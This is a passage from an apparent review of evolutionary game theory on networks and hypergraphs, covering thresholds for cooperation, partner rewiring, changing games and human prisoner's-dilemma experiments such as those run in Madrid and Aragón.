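We need only two walkers, however, to tell whether a cooperator is more likely to take over a population of defectors than a defector is to take over a population of cooperators. Under weak selection, the cooperator has the better chance in any such game if σR + S > T + σP, where σ = ((b/c)* + 1)/((b/c)* − 1). On two joined stars, σ is 7/3, so selection favours rowing in the rowing game with a cost of 5. On a single star, σ is 1, as in a large mixed population, and selection favours idling.

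In practice, computing power limits the size of network the formula can handle, because it needs a meeting time for every pair of players. For 5,000 players, about the largest population in the literature, that means solving 12.5 million simultaneous equations. Wang and colleagues note that a laptop runs out of memory at about 1,000 players, although it can easily simulate a grid of 160,000.

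## Group games on networks

In the donation game, players help their neighbours one at a time. The public goods game is harder to represent on a network because each contribution goes to a whole group, while the links in an ordinary network join only pairs of players.

### When pairs are not enough

Some group games are sums of pairwise games. Suppose a cooperator in a group of three pays c and gives b to each of the other two. Each player gains b from every cooperating partner, whatever the third player does, so separate donation games between pairs would give the same payoffs. Sheng, McAvoy and colleagues (2026) note in *Hyperedge approximation for stochastic processes on higher-order networks* that pairwise theory is enough for such games. The public goods game is also a sum of pairwise games if every contribution adds the same amount to the pool.

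A group game cannot be reduced to a sum of pairwise games when the value of a contribution depends on what others do. If it takes three people to carry a piano, one willing partner is worth nothing, but two are worth a lot. In a sum of pairwise games, the second willing partner would add the same value as the first.

Sadekar, Civilini and colleagues (2025), in *Drivers of cooperation in social dilemmas on higher‐order networks*, point out that a player in a three-player game can face a cooperator and a defector at once, which adds two payoffs that pairwise games lack, one for cooperating and one for defecting. In their pairwise game, R = 1, T = 1.1, P = 0 and S = −0.1, so playing a cooperator and a defector separately would give a cooperator 0.9 in total and a defector 1.1. In their three-player game, a defector facing both gets 0.7, and they varied the cooperator's payoff from 0.4 to 2.1.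 Above 0.7, cooperating is the better reply. Cooperation also rose higher when players could use different strategies in pairs and in trios than when they had to use the same one in both.

### Two ways to place a group on a network

Suppose Ann, Ben and Cleo run a market stall together, and Cleo and Dan share a garden. An ordinary network links the three stallholders to one another and Cleo to Dan. In the usual method, each player organises a game with all their neighbours. Ann's and Ben's games each include the three stallholders, Dan's includes only Cleo and Dan, and Cleo's includes all four people. The stallholders therefore play twice as a trio, and Ann and Dan share a pool in Cleo's game, although they don't know each other and the four people aren't a real group.

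A hypergraph records the groups themselves, using links called hyperedges that can each join any number of players. This example has two hyperedges, one for the stall and one for the garden, so Cleo plays two games and the others play one each. *Evolutionary dynamics of higher-order interactions in social networks* (Alvarez-Rodriguez, Battiston and colleagues, 2020) argues for hypergraphs because an ordinary network does not determine who belongs to which group. Groups centred on each player are still useful when help also reaches friends of friends.

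### Paying per game or in total

When every player organises a game with its neighbours, a hub belongs to far more groups than most players do. In 2008 Francisco Santos, Marta Santos and Jorge Pacheco studied this effect on scale-free networks under two contribution rules. A cooperator contributed either a fixed amount to each game or a fixed total split equally among its games.

Whether cooperators contribute a fixed amount per game or a fixed total matters most for hubs. Suppose a hub has 49 cooperating neighbours with no other links, the multiplication factor r is 1.5, and each player's payoffs are added up over all its games. The hub belongs to 49 groups of two and one group of 50. If each cooperator contributes 1 per game, the hub earns 38.2 by defecting and 25.0 by cooperating, which is 35% less. If each cooperator contributes 1 in total, split equally among its games, a cooperating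 hub puts only 0.02 into each. The hub then earns 19.1 by defecting and 18.8 by cooperating, which is about 1% less.

A cooperating hub can therefore keep a payoff high enough for its neighbours to copy it, and it benefits when they do. Santos and his co-authors found that differences in the number and size of players' groups promoted cooperation, especially when everyone contributed the same total. A fixed total is a natural assumption for time, which people have to divide among their groups, but a less natural one for membership fees.

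### A hypergraph that behaves like a mixed population

Alvarez-Rodriguez and colleagues placed 1,000 players on random hypergraphs with groups of two to five. A cooperator contributed 1 to every game, and a player's payoff was its average earnings per game. At each step, a random player picked one of its groups and compared its own payoff with the highest in that group. The player was more likely to copy the top earner's strategy when the gap was larger.

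Cooperators survived when the multiplication factor r, divided by the group size G, was above a critical value. This value approached 1 as the number of groups increased, so the critical r approached G, as in a mixed population. With barely enough groups to connect everyone, the critical value was lower because cooperators could survive in half-isolated parts of the hypergraph.

Hubs connect these parts, and on scale-free hypergraphs the critical value moved closer to 1. This contradicts the 2008 result. The most likely reason is that Alvarez-Rodriguez and colleagues averaged payoffs, which also removes a hub's advantage in the donation game. In *Emergence of cooperation in nonlinear higher-order public goods games*, Llabrés, Sadekar and colleagues (2026) summed payoffs instead and found that scale-free hypergraphs helped cooperation. In their simulations of 2,400 players, cooperation spread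 most easily when the first cooperators were hubs. When the first cooperators were the players in the fewest groups, cooperation needed a higher benefit than in a mixed population.

The multiplication factor r may depend on group size. Suppose r = aG² and half of all games are played in pairs and half in groups of five. In a well-mixed population, cooperation spreads if a exceeds 1/3.5, or about 0.29. At that threshold, r is 1.14 in pairs and 7.14 in groups of five, so a contributor loses 0.43 per unit contributed in each small game and gains the same amount in each large one.

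Alvarez-Rodriguez and colleagues also estimated how r depends on team size, using the number of authors on articles in 13 physics journals. The best size was three authors for *Physical Review Letters* and five for *Physical Review Applied*. The method assumes that scientists already choose team sizes in proportion to their benefits, so this is an interpretation rather than a test.

### A threshold for trios

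Death-birth updating gives a different result from a well-mixed population. Suppose each player belongs to two trios, and so has four neighbours, and adds up the payoffs from both. Under weak selection, a cooperator and a defector compete for a vacant place.

- The cooperator pays 1 into each of its two games and gets back r/3 from each, a net change of 2r/3 − 2.
- Leaving out the individual that died, the cooperator has on average one more cooperating partner than the defector, just as on an ordinary network. That partner's contribution is worth r/3.

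The cooperator is ahead if r/3 + 2r/3 is greater than 2, so r must exceed 2. In a mixed population the extra partner is missing, and r must exceed 3. At r = 2.4, the cooperator is ahead by 0.4 on the hypergraph and behind by 0.4 in the mixed population. If everyone belongs to m groups of size G, the condition is

r > mG/(m + 1).

*Evolutionary game dynamics for higher-order interactions* (Guo, Meng and Li, 2025) derived this rule and compared it with the rules for pairs and for groups centred on each player. The hypergraph always had the lowest threshold, and they concluded that higher-order interaction favours cooperation. The table compares the three rules for large populations in which everyone has four neighbours.

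| Form of interaction | Threshold | Threshold in a mixed population | Help to others per unit of net cost, at the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donation game in pairs | b/c > 4 | none | 4 |
| Two trios per player | r > 2 | r > 3 | 4 |
| Groups of five, centred on each player | r > 3.57 | r > 5 | 10 |

The last column shows that the trios' advantage over pairs disappears once the share returned to the contributor is subtracted from the cost. At r = 2, a member of a trio who contributes 1 gets 2/3 back, so the net cost is 1/3. The other two members receive 4/3 between them, four times the net cost. The rule for trios is therefore b/c > k with k = 4, and the same conversion works for any m and G. Sheng and colleagues, who derived the same rule for pairs and trios, also say that the public goods game is a weaker dilemma than the donation game because of the returned share.

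By this measure, cooperation is harder in groups centred on each player than in pairs. On a square grid, a contributor also helps the eight players two steps away, who are its rivals under death-birth updating.

Greater overlap between groups can lower the threshold that r must exceed. If everyone belongs to four groups of four that share at most one member, everyone has 12 neighbours and the threshold is 3.2. If the players instead form a ring and each group consists of four consecutive players, they meet their nearest neighbours in three groups and more distant ones in fewer. The effective number of neighbours then falls to about 5.1 and the threshold to about 2.5. Guo and colleagues found that, in large populations, mG/(m + 1) is the highest threshold for any arrangement in which all groups are the same size and all players belong to the same number of groups.

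Researchers also disagree about the effect of group size. Sheng and colleagues found that larger groups create a stronger dilemma. Burgio, Matamalas and colleagues (2020), in *Evolution of Cooperation in the Presence of Higher-Order Interactions*, expect the support from population structure to grow with group size when some players belong to more groups than others. Alvarez-Rodriguez and colleagues found that larger groups do better on sparse hypergraphs, but they measured r/G, whereas Sheng and colleagues measured the benefit without dividing by group size. In the rule above, the threshold for r rises in proportion to G, while the threshold for r/G is m/(m + 1) for groups of any size.

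### Groups around every player, on any network

Wang and Su (2026), in *Public goods games on any population structure*, derived the exact threshold for cooperation under weak selection when each player organises a game with its neighbours. Like the formula for the donation game, theirs uses the meeting times of two random walkers, and it also includes the help that players receive from their neighbours' neighbours.

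Triangles in the network affect the threshold for group games, although they do not affect it for the donation game. On a large grid where everyone has eight neighbours, the threshold under death-birth updating is 5.79, whereas Guo and colleagues' formula for networks without triangles would give 7.36. Under pairwise comparison, the grid does not help cooperation. *Spatial public goods games on any population structure* (Wang and Su, 2024) gives thresholds of 5 for groups of five and 9 for groups of nine, exactly the points at which contributors get back what they put in.

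On a star, no finite benefit favours cooperation in the donation game, but the public goods game favours it when r exceeds 4. Under death-birth updating, a leaf competes only with other leaves. Each leaf belongs to its own group of two and to the hub's large group. The hub's group gives every leaf the same share, so only the leaves' own groups and their contributions affect the comparison. A cooperating leaf contributes 2 in total and gets back r/2 from its contribution to its own group, so it does better than a defecting leaf if r is above 4.

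But a leaf no longer faces a dilemma once it gets back more than it contributes. With nine leaves, this happens at r = 3.33, which is below the threshold at which selection favours cooperation. When two large stars are joined at their hubs, the threshold is 1.82, and both hubs and leaves still get back less than they contribute at that point. If players add up their payoffs instead of averaging them, the threshold falls to 1.

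Wang and Su also calculated thresholds for all 12,111 connected networks of three to eight players. Under pairwise comparison, the threshold was at most 30 on 98.6% of them, and only fully connected networks never favoured cooperation. Under the same rule, no network favoured cooperation in the donation game. They conclude that group games have a fundamental advantage. But no group in these networks has more than eight members, so once r exceeds 8, contributors in every game get back more than they put in. With a threshold of 20 or 30, selection still disfavours cooperation at values of r well above 8, where there is no dilemma.

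The same caution applies to real networks. In a network of 16 tribes in the highlands of New Guinea, linked by alliances, the threshold for r was between 1.83 and 2.33 times the average number of neighbours, depending on the update rule and on how payoffs were combined. The average tribe has 7.25 neighbours, so r would have to be at least 13, while the average group has only 8.25 members. Wang and Su conclude that networks alone cannot fully explain cooperation in such populations.

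### Copying from a successful group

On a hypergraph, a player can first choose a group and then choose a member of it to copy. *Emergence of cooperation promoted by higher-order strategy updates* (Wang, Yi and colleagues, 2025) compared five such update rules under weak selection. Its formulas give the following thresholds for a large population in which each player belongs to two groups of three that have no other member in common.

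| How a player updates | Threshold for r |
|---|---|
| Favours successful groups, then copies a random member | 1.5 |
| Favours successful groups, then successful members | 2 |
| The same, but the player's own payoff also counts | 2.4 |
| Picks a random group, then favours successful members | 3 |
| Picks a random group, then compares itself with a random member | 3 |

Groups with more cooperators earn more, so favouring successful groups leads players towards cooperators. Within a group, though, defectors earn more than cooperators, so favouring successful members leads players back towards defectors. Favouring only successful groups avoids this second effect, and its advantage increases with group size. If everyone belongs to two groups of 100, the threshold for cooperation is about 2 when players favour successful groups, 67 when they favour successful members and 100 in a mixed population.

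The update rule also explains much of the disagreement about hypergraphs. Alvarez-Rodriguez and colleagues let players pick a random group and compare themselves with the member with the highest payoff, and found the same threshold as in a mixed population. Guo and colleagues and Sheng and colleagues used death-birth updating and found a lower threshold. Llabrés and colleagues used pairwise comparison and found that hypergraphs in which every player belongs to the same number of groups behaved like a mixed population. They attribute this result to the update rule and warn against treating it as a general property of such hypergraphs.

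### Contributions that build on one another

Sheng and colleagues also derived thresholds for public goods that cannot be split into pairwise games. The first contributor adds b to the pool, the second adds sb, and the third adds s²b. Each contribution therefore adds more than the one before if s is above 1, and less if s is below 1. The table gives the critical value of b/c in trios under death-birth updating and weak selection.

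| s | First contributor gains above | Third contributor gains above | Threshold with very many trios per player | Threshold with two trios per player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 | 12 | 4.24 | 3.22 |
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.75 | 1.64 | 0.93 |

With s = 2 and b/c between 0.75 and 3, a player loses by contributing alone but gains by joining two other contributors, as in the stag hunt. In a well-mixed population, cooperation then spreads only if enough players cooperate at the start. With s = 0.5 and b/c between 3 and 12, a player gains by contributing alone but loses by being the third contributor, as in the snowdrift game, and a well-mixed population settles into a stable mixture of cooperators and defectors. Under weak selection, each range has a single critical value of b/c above which cooperation is favoured, and having few groups lowers that value.

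Real populations contain groups of different sizes, and their goods may have different values of s. Llabrés and colleagues studied mixed populations that play some games in pairs and others in trios. When b/c is 2.1 and all games are in pairs with s = 0.5, cooperators settle at about 10% of the population. If one game in ten is instead in a trio with s = 3, cooperators still settle at about 9% when they start out rare, but they take over completely when they start above 60%.

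## Networks and games that change with behaviour

On most of the networks described so far, players cannot leave their neighbours, and the payoff for each combination of choices is fixed. But people can drop a partner who never helps, and a pasture that everyone overgrazes feeds fewer animals the next year. Such changes can reduce a defector's own payoff, even in a dense network.

### Dropping a partner who defects

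Many real networks are too dense for the rule b/c > k to explain cooperation. Santos, Pacheco and Lenaerts (2006), in *Cooperation Prevails When Individuals Adjust Their Social Ties*, cite averages of 15 co-authors among biologists and 30 contacts in a network of film actors. They simulated 1,000 players who could change their ties as well as their strategies. Everyone started with the same number of randomly chosen neighbours, between 10 and 40, and half the players started as cooperators. In the hardest case, b was 2 and c was 1.

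All players, including defectors, prefer cooperating neighbours. What happens to a tie depends on the two players it joins.

- Two cooperators keep their tie.
- If a cooperator is tied to a defector, only the cooperator wants to leave. It succeeds with a probability that rises with its payoff relative to the defector's, and then links to a random neighbour of the defector.
- Two defectors both want to leave. One of them, more often the one with the higher payoff, keeps the tie and redirects it to a neighbour of the other.

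Choosing one of the defector's neighbours requires only local information. It is also a reasonable way to find a cooperator, because defectors look for cooperators too. Payoffs only slightly affect which player's choice prevails. If each player has 30 neighbours and half of them cooperate, a cooperator earns 0 and a defector 30, but the cooperator still gets to leave 46% of the time.

The ratio W measures how often players reconsider their ties compared with their strategies. At W = 0 the ties are fixed, and defectors win as they do in a mixed population. With 30 neighbours each, cooperators eliminate the defectors once W exceeds about 4. At that ratio, only about a quarter of the 15,000 ties come up for review in the time the average player reconsiders its strategy once. The critical value of W rises with the number of neighbours, since there are more ties to change. It falls when payoffs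 have less influence on decisions, because cooperators then survive longer while they find each other.

A simplified calculation shows why rewiring helps cooperation. In a mixed population playing the running example, with b = 3 and c = 1, suppose ties between cooperators are always active, but ties between cooperators and defectors are active only half the time because cooperators keep breaking them. A cooperator still gets 2 from another cooperator, but a defector now gets 1.5 from a cooperator instead of 3. Cooperating is now the best reply to a cooperator, so the prisoner's dilemma has become a stag hunt, and cooperators spread once they exceed 50% of the population. If ties with defectors are active only a quarter of the time, the threshold falls to one sixth. Because this is below one third, under weak selection even a lone cooperator has a better chance of taking over than a neutral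 mutant.

Rewiring also creates hubs in a network that started without any. Near the critical W, the few surviving cooperators attract so many ties that the best-connected player has more neighbours than at any other value of W. At higher values, more cooperators survive and compete for ties, so the ties are spread more evenly.

Santos and colleagues contrast their result at b/c = 2 with the fixed-network rule, which would require b/c to exceed 30. If anything, this understates the difference, because their players copy by pairwise comparison. Under pairwise comparison, a fixed network where every player has the same number of neighbours does not favour cooperation, however large the benefit, at least when selection is weak.

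Models of this kind can easily assume the result they are meant to explain. Perc and Szolnoki warn that if a rule makes cooperators link only with other cooperators, the spread of cooperation is unsurprising. The model of Santos and colleagues largely avoids this problem because cooperators and defectors follow the same rule, but it assumes that everyone can recognise defectors and leave them without penalty.

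### Experiments on choosing partners

Rand, Arbesman and Christakis (2011), in *Dynamic Social Networks Promote Cooperation in Experiments with Humans*, tested whether people cooperate more when they can change their network ties. Cooperation declined when the experimenters fixed the network, reshuffled it at random every round, or let players change their ties only rarely, but it stayed high when players could change ties often. Players tended to break ties with defectors and form new ones with cooperators.

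In a 2012 experiment, groups of 24 people played a repeated prisoner's dilemma and could delete ties and propose new ones. The experimenters varied how often players could do this, and cooperation rose significantly under a wide range of conditions. Wardil and Hauert (2016), in *Targeted Cooperative Actions Shape Social Networks*, point out that players here could end a tie alone but needed the other player's consent to start one. A defector whom others dropped therefore could not exploit new partners unless they agreed to a tie.

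The best rate of partner change is less clear. The review *Networks of reliable reputations and cooperation* reports that cooperation increases when people can change partners more often. But Wardil and Hauert describe another experiment in which new ties did not need consent and cooperation was highest at intermediate rates.

Wardil and Hauert's experiment started with no ties between participants. In each of 60 rounds, participants could start or stop helping up to two others. Each act of help cost the donor 1 token per round and gave the recipient 2. Sessions had about 30 people, who could see how much others earned and how many people they helped. By the end, the average participant was helping 62% of the others when participants could not see who was helping them, and 69% when they could. The difference was not statistically significant, so cooperation did not depend on being able to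 repay a particular helper.

People who helped few others also received help from few, but the data are insufficient to determine whether giving less led people to lose helpers or the reverse. About 60% of new ties went to people earning less than the donor, and most of the ties that donors cut were to people earning more. Wardil and Hauert conclude that dislike of unequal payoffs guided these choices more consistently than generosity did. The model of Santos and colleagues instead assumes that people simply seek out generous partners.

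Real partners are harder to assess and to leave. Antonioni, Tomassini and Sánchez (2015), in *Short-Range Mobility and the Evolution of Cooperation*, summarise experiments in which cooperation usually survived when players had to pay to change a tie, but could suffer when they had to pay to find out how their neighbours behaved.

### Moving away

In physical space, people cannot usually drop one neighbour and keep the rest. Antonioni and colleagues put 80 students, in four sessions of 20, on a virtual grid of 64 cells. In each round, every student chose to cooperate or defect with all their neighbours and could then move to an adjacent empty cell. The experiment doubled the payoffs of the running example, then added 2 points for every neighbour.

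About 40% of the students cooperated at first, but this soon fell to about 20%, a level typical of experiments on fixed grids. Small clusters of cooperators formed in most sessions but broke up within a few rounds. Cooperators at the edge of a cluster grew tired of being exploited and either moved away or started to defect. Players who moved away from a defector also left their cooperating neighbours behind. By the end, only 10% to 20% of players moved in any round.

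Antonioni and colleagues conclude that clusters support cooperation only if people have complete control over whom they interact with. Their experiment is consistent with this explanation but doesn't rule out others, because they compared their results with earlier experiments instead of running a version without movement. The payoffs also gave cooperators little reason to flee, since a defecting neighbour brought them 0 points, the same as an empty cell.

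### Ties that change for other reasons

Most contacts begin and end for reasons that have nothing to do with cooperation, such as timetables and office hours. In *Evolution of cooperation on temporal networks*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2020) simulated games on records of face-to-face contacts at a conference, in an office and in a French high school. They divided each record into periods of 1 to 24 hours and made a separate network for each period. Players completed a fixed number of rounds on one network before moving to the next. For comparison, Li and colleagues built a permanent network that linked every pair of people who had ever met.

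Cooperation was usually more common on the changing networks, over a broad range of speeds. Very fast change was the exception because it broke up groups of cooperators before they could establish themselves. An earlier study had concluded that changing contacts favour defectors, but its players played only one round on each network.

Part of the advantage probably comes from players having fewer neighbours in any one period than in the permanent network. In the simulations on artificial networks, the advantage shrank when a larger share of the links was active at once, which supports this explanation.

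Li and colleagues measured how much a network changes by dividing the number of links that appear or disappear between two periods by the number present in at least one of them. If both periods have ten links and share five, ten of the 15 links change, so the measure is two thirds. Cooperation did best at intermediate values. Human contacts also come in bursts separated by long gaps, and this hurt cooperators. Cooperation increased when Li and colleagues removed the bursts by shuffling the times and participants of the contacts.

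The order of contacts can also affect cooperation. Meng, McAvoy and Li (2025), in *Promoting collective cooperation through temporal interactions*, derived a condition for cooperation that applies to any timing of links. They found that cooperation benefits most if hubs take part in the later interactions.

### When defection spoils the game

Behaviour can also change the payoffs. Hilbe, Šimsa and colleagues (2018), in *Evolution of cooperation in stochastic games*, studied repeated games in which the value of a shared resource depends on how the players treated it before. Defectors then lose in two ways, because their partners stop cooperating and the resource deteriorates.

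Suppose two players use win-stay, lose-shift in a donation game with c = 1. If b is always 1.8, a player gains by defecting once, because b is less than 2c. Now suppose b is 1.8 only after a round of mutual cooperation and 1.2 otherwise. A player who defects once gets 1.8, then 0, then 0.2 when cooperation resumes. The total is 2.0, compared with 2.4 for three rounds of mutual cooperation. The players can therefore sustain cooperation, although either would gain by defecting once if b were fixed at 1.8 or at 1.2.

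Kleshnina, Hilbe and colleagues (2023) found in *The effect of environmental information on evolution of cooperation in stochastic games* that players in some games need to know the state of the resource to cooperate, while in others they cooperate most without this information.

Su, McAvoy and colleagues (2019), in *Evolutionary dynamics with game transitions*, showed that a changing game can help even players who always cooperate or always defect. Each pair of neighbours on a network has its own game. If both cooperate, the benefit in their next game is b₁, and otherwise it is a smaller amount, b₂. Under weak selection and death-birth updating, in a large population where everyone has k neighbours, cooperators have a better chance of taking over than defectors if

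b₁/c > k − (k − 1)/2 × (b₁ − b₂)/c.

If c = 1, b₁ = 3 and b₂ = 2, the threshold with four neighbours is 4 − 1.5 = 2.5. Cooperation succeeds because b₁ exceeds 2.5, although selection would oppose it if b were always 3 or always 2.

This happens because a cooperator and a defector who are neighbours always end up in the poorer game. The defector therefore gets 2 from the cooperator instead of 3, which is no more than a cooperator gets from another cooperator. The cooperator still loses 1 to the defector, so some of the dilemma remains.

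With 100 neighbours and the same difference of 1 between the benefits, the threshold falls from 100 to 50.5. This difference is small compared with a benefit of 50, but it equals the cost of cooperating, so it cancels the gain from exploiting a cooperator. The table shows how the threshold depends on what leads to the better game.

| Game after mutual cooperation | Game after only one player cooperates | Threshold for b₁/c, 100 neighbours |
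|---|---|---|
| better | worse | 50.5 |
| better | better | 100 |
| worse | worse | 101 |
| worse | better | 150.5 |

The game that follows mutual defection does not affect these thresholds, because defectors provide no benefit in either game. The effect is slightly weaker if only the games of players competing for a vacant place can change. With four neighbours and the same payoffs, the threshold is then 2.74 instead of 2.5.

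Su and colleagues found that under birth-death updating and pairwise comparison, where no fixed donation game favours cooperation, a changing game favours it if b₁ − b₂ > 2c, whatever the number of neighbours. The network plays no part in this result. In a well-mixed population with the same payoffs, cooperators do better than defectors once their share exceeds c/(b₁ − b₂), and this threshold is below one half exactly when b₁ − b₂ > 2c.

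These results depend on players' behaviour influencing which game they play next. Pi, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Variable Games in Structured Populations*, studied games that change for outside reasons, such as the seasons. The condition for cooperation then has the same form as in a fixed game, with payoffs averaged according to how often players face each game. This influence can be probabilistic, however. In simulations by Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Evolutionary Cooperation with Game Transitions via Markov Decision Chain in Networked Population*, behaviour affected only the probabilities of moving between games, and faster transitions led to more cooperation.

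### When a changing game hinders cooperation

*Effects of Stochastic Games on Evolutionary Dynamics in Structured Populations* extends the analysis to any network and to other dilemmas. On a scale-free network, with a cost of cooperation of 1, the threshold for the donation game fell from 9.92 to 6.84 when mutual cooperation raised the next round's benefit by 1. In the snowdrift game, the same kind of change raised the threshold. The table gives the values for large networks, with b₁ − b₂ equal to c.

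| Network | Game | Threshold, fixed game | Threshold, changing game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two stars, linked at their hubs | donation | 2.5 | 1.92 |
| Two stars, linked at their hubs | snowdrift | 0.89 | 1.07 |
| Star with its leaves also linked in pairs | donation | 8 | 5.6 |
| Star with its leaves also linked in pairs | snowdrift | 1.13 | 1.52 |

In the donation game, a lower benefit in mixed pairs hurts only the defector, because the cooperator receives nothing. In the snowdrift game, it hurts both, because a driver who shovels alone also gets home. The lower benefit hurts cooperators more while they are rare. In a large mixed population under weak selection, a lone mutant's chance of taking over depends on how its type would do if it made up a third of the population. At that share, two thirds of a cooperator's partners are defectors and one third of a defector's partners are cooperators,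 so the lower benefit reduces a cooperator's payoff twice as often as a defector's.

The same reasoning applies to a two-player public goods game, in which a lone contributor gets back part of their contribution. The change made cooperation harder there too. Hilbe and colleagues found the opposite for public goods, but their players met repeatedly and could respond to each other's behaviour.

The harm in the snowdrift game is limited. In a snowdrift game, the benefit b exceeds the cost c of shovelling, so on the star with paired leaves, the change matters only if b₁ is between 1.13 and 1.52 times the cost. In this range b₂ is below the cost, so the poorer game is no longer a snowdrift game. The harm also depends on how it is measured. On networks where everyone has the same number of neighbours, the change has no effect on whether a cooperator is more likely to take over than a defector.

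The donation game loses its advantage if defection raises the cost of cooperating instead of lowering the benefit. Only the cooperator in a mixed pair bears that cost, so raising it makes cooperation harder in both games.

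## People playing on fixed networks

The rule that b/c must exceed k assumes that players copy successful neighbours. To test whether fixed networks also help people cooperate, experimenters link each participant to a few anonymous others by computer. In each round, participants either cooperate with all their neighbours or defect against all of them. In most designs they then see what each neighbour did and earned. The usual control shuffles everyone's position after each round, which keeps the number of partners the same but prevents cooperators from staying together.

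### Grids, cliques and hubs

Traulsen, Semmann and colleagues (2010), in *Human strategy updating in evolutionary games*, divided 400 students into groups of 16. Each group played on a 4 × 4 grid whose edges wrapped around, so everyone had four neighbours. The payoffs were those of the running example in units of 10 cents, plus 10 cents per game: two cooperators got 30 cents each, two defectors got 10 cents each, and a defector who met a cooperator got 40 cents while the cooperator got nothing. Fifteen groups kept the same neighbours for 25 rounds, and ten groups got new neighbours every round.

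In the first round, 70.0% of the students with fixed neighbours cooperated, as did 70.6% of those in the control groups. Cooperation then declined in both groups, with no significant difference between them, and stable clusters of cooperators never formed.

Traulsen and colleagues blamed frequent changes of strategy. A cooperator with four cooperating neighbours switched to defection 28% of the time, and a defector with four defecting neighbours switched to cooperation 25% of the time. These players had no neighbour to copy the new strategy from, so theorists count such switches as exploration, the human counterpart of mutation. Exploration breaks up clusters of cooperators quickly. If a cooperator and its four neighbours each have a 72% chance of continuing to cooperate, all five do so in the next round only 19% of the time.

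Exploration became rarer during the game, however. In the first round, 38% of choices did not fit "copy the best", and this share fell by about 4% per round, which gives 15% in round 25 and 8% in round 40. Helbing and Yu therefore argued that 25 rounds were too few in *The Future of Social Experimenting* (2010). In their simulations with declining exploration, cooperation recovered after about 40 rounds, although the simulated players also played against themselves, as in Nowak and May's model.

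Longer experiments with people have not shown such a recovery. In *Social Experiments in the Mesoscale*, Grujić, Fosco and colleagues (2010) followed Nowak and May's model as closely as they could. They put 169 students in Madrid on a 13 × 13 grid with eight neighbours each. Two cooperators earned 7 cents each, a defector earned 10 cents from a cooperator, and every other payoff was zero. The students played 47 rounds with fixed neighbours, then 60 with shuffled neighbours, then 58 with fixed neighbours on a new grid.

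Cooperation began above 50% and took about 25 rounds to settle at a low level. It stayed around 20% throughout the rounds with shuffled neighbours. When the neighbours were fixed again, it started at 32% and soon fell back to about the same level. The temptation to defect, in Nowak and May's terms, was 10/7, or about 1.43. In Segovia-Martin's simulations of "copy the best" with eight neighbours, 88% of the grid still cooperated at a temptation of 1.45.

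The arrangement of the links made little difference in *Cooperation and Contagion in Web-Based, Networked Public Goods Experiments* (Suri and Watts, 2011). Groups of 24 people played a public goods game online for ten rounds, and each person had five neighbours. The five networks ranged from four separate cliques, in which all six members were linked to one another, to a random network in which a player's neighbours were rarely linked to each other. Over 23 sessions, contributions declined in much the same way on all five.

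An earlier experiment by Cassar found less cooperation on some networks than on others. Suri and Watts argue that the gap probably came from chance differences in how generously the groups began, because it was about as large in the first 20 rounds as at the end.

To find out why cliques did not help, Suri and Watts replaced four players in each network with programs that always contributed everything or always contributed nothing. People next to a generous program gave more, and people next to one that contributed nothing gave less. Triangles made neighbours' contributions more alike, but lowered them as easily as they raised them. The generous programs influenced only their direct neighbours, and people next to two of them gave less than people next to one. Some participants apparently saw a very generous neighbourhood as a chance to free ride.

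The largest of these experiments tested hubs, which had produced the most cooperation in simulations. Gracia-Lázaro, Ferrer and colleagues (2012), in *Heterogeneous networks do not promote cooperation when humans play a Prisoner's Dilemma*, recruited 1,229 pupils aged 17 and 18 from 42 schools in Aragón, Spain. They placed 625 on a 25 × 25 grid with four neighbours each, and 604 on a network where the number of neighbours ranged from 2 to 16. The payoffs had the same proportions as in the Madrid experiment.

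Cooperation followed nearly the same course on both networks, starting at about 60%, dropping quickly to about 40%, and then declining slowly to about 30% over 51 rounds. Pupils with many neighbours did not cooperate significantly more or less than the rest.

All the pupils played the shuffled version second, after they had already learned to defect, so its low cooperation from the start is weak evidence of how newcomers would play. This problem does not affect the comparison between the two networks.

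The other feature is that each pupil saw a neighbour's earnings divided by the neighbour's number of links and multiplied by the pupil's own number of links. In simulations, hubs are influential because their total earnings are large, but on the pupils' screens a hub with 16 neighbours looked no richer than a pupil with two who earned as much per game. The experiment therefore shows that hubs alone are not enough to sustain cooperation, but it did not test whether people would imitate hubs that were visibly rich.

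### Moody conditional cooperation

Students in the Madrid experiment do not seem to have copied their most successful neighbours. "Copy the best" matched more than 70% of their choices, but it matched nearly as many when Grujić and colleagues shuffled the students' positions in the data. In a questionnaire afterwards, no student reported having imitated the best neighbour.

Players' choices depended on how many of their neighbours had cooperated in the previous round and on their own previous choice. Grujić and colleagues called this pattern moody conditional cooperation. People who have just cooperated are more likely to cooperate again if more of their neighbours cooperated. People who have just defected are unlikely to cooperate, and slightly less likely if many of their neighbours cooperated.

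The same pattern appeared in Aragón. Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues fitted lines to the pupils' choices on the grid and estimated these chances of cooperating in the next round.

| The pupil's last action | No neighbour cooperated | All neighbours cooperated |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperated | 46% | 58% |
| Defected | 35% | 20% |

On the network with hubs, the chance rose from 48% to 60% after cooperating and hardly changed after defecting.

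These averages combine people who behaved differently. In the first part of the Madrid experiment, Grujić and colleagues classified 125 of the 169 students as moody conditional cooperators, 41 as defectors who paid little or no attention to their neighbours, and 3 as cooperators who were similarly unresponsive. By the last part, the counts were 91, 69 and 9, respectively. All three types had similar average earnings in the last part, so players had little reason to change type.

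### Why the network drops out

The table explains why the two networks in Aragón gave the same result. Let x be the share of pupils who cooperate, and suppose for the moment that cooperators and defectors have equally many cooperating neighbours. The share in the next round is then

x(0.46 + 0.12x) + (1 − x)(0.35 − 0.15x).

This equals x when x is about 37%, which lies between the 60% at the start and the 30% at the end.

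The network can change this figure only by giving cooperators more cooperating neighbours than defectors have. Under the table's rule, a gap of 10 percentage points raises cooperation in the next round by only about 0.6 points, because people's choices respond weakly to their neighbours. The rule does not include payoffs, so higher earnings within a cluster of cooperators do not help cooperation spread.

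A fixed rule like this leads to a constant level of cooperation, so it cannot explain the slow decline from 40% to 30%. Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues suggest that some moody cooperators gradually became defectors.

Cimini and Sánchez (2014), in *How evolution affects network reciprocity in Prisoner's Dilemma*, checked whether ignoring neighbours' payoffs has this effect in general. They simulated seven rules for changing strategy in a mixed population and on five fixed networks, including a real network of e-mail contacts. Under the four rules in which players copy neighbours according to their payoffs, the final level of cooperation depended heavily on the network.

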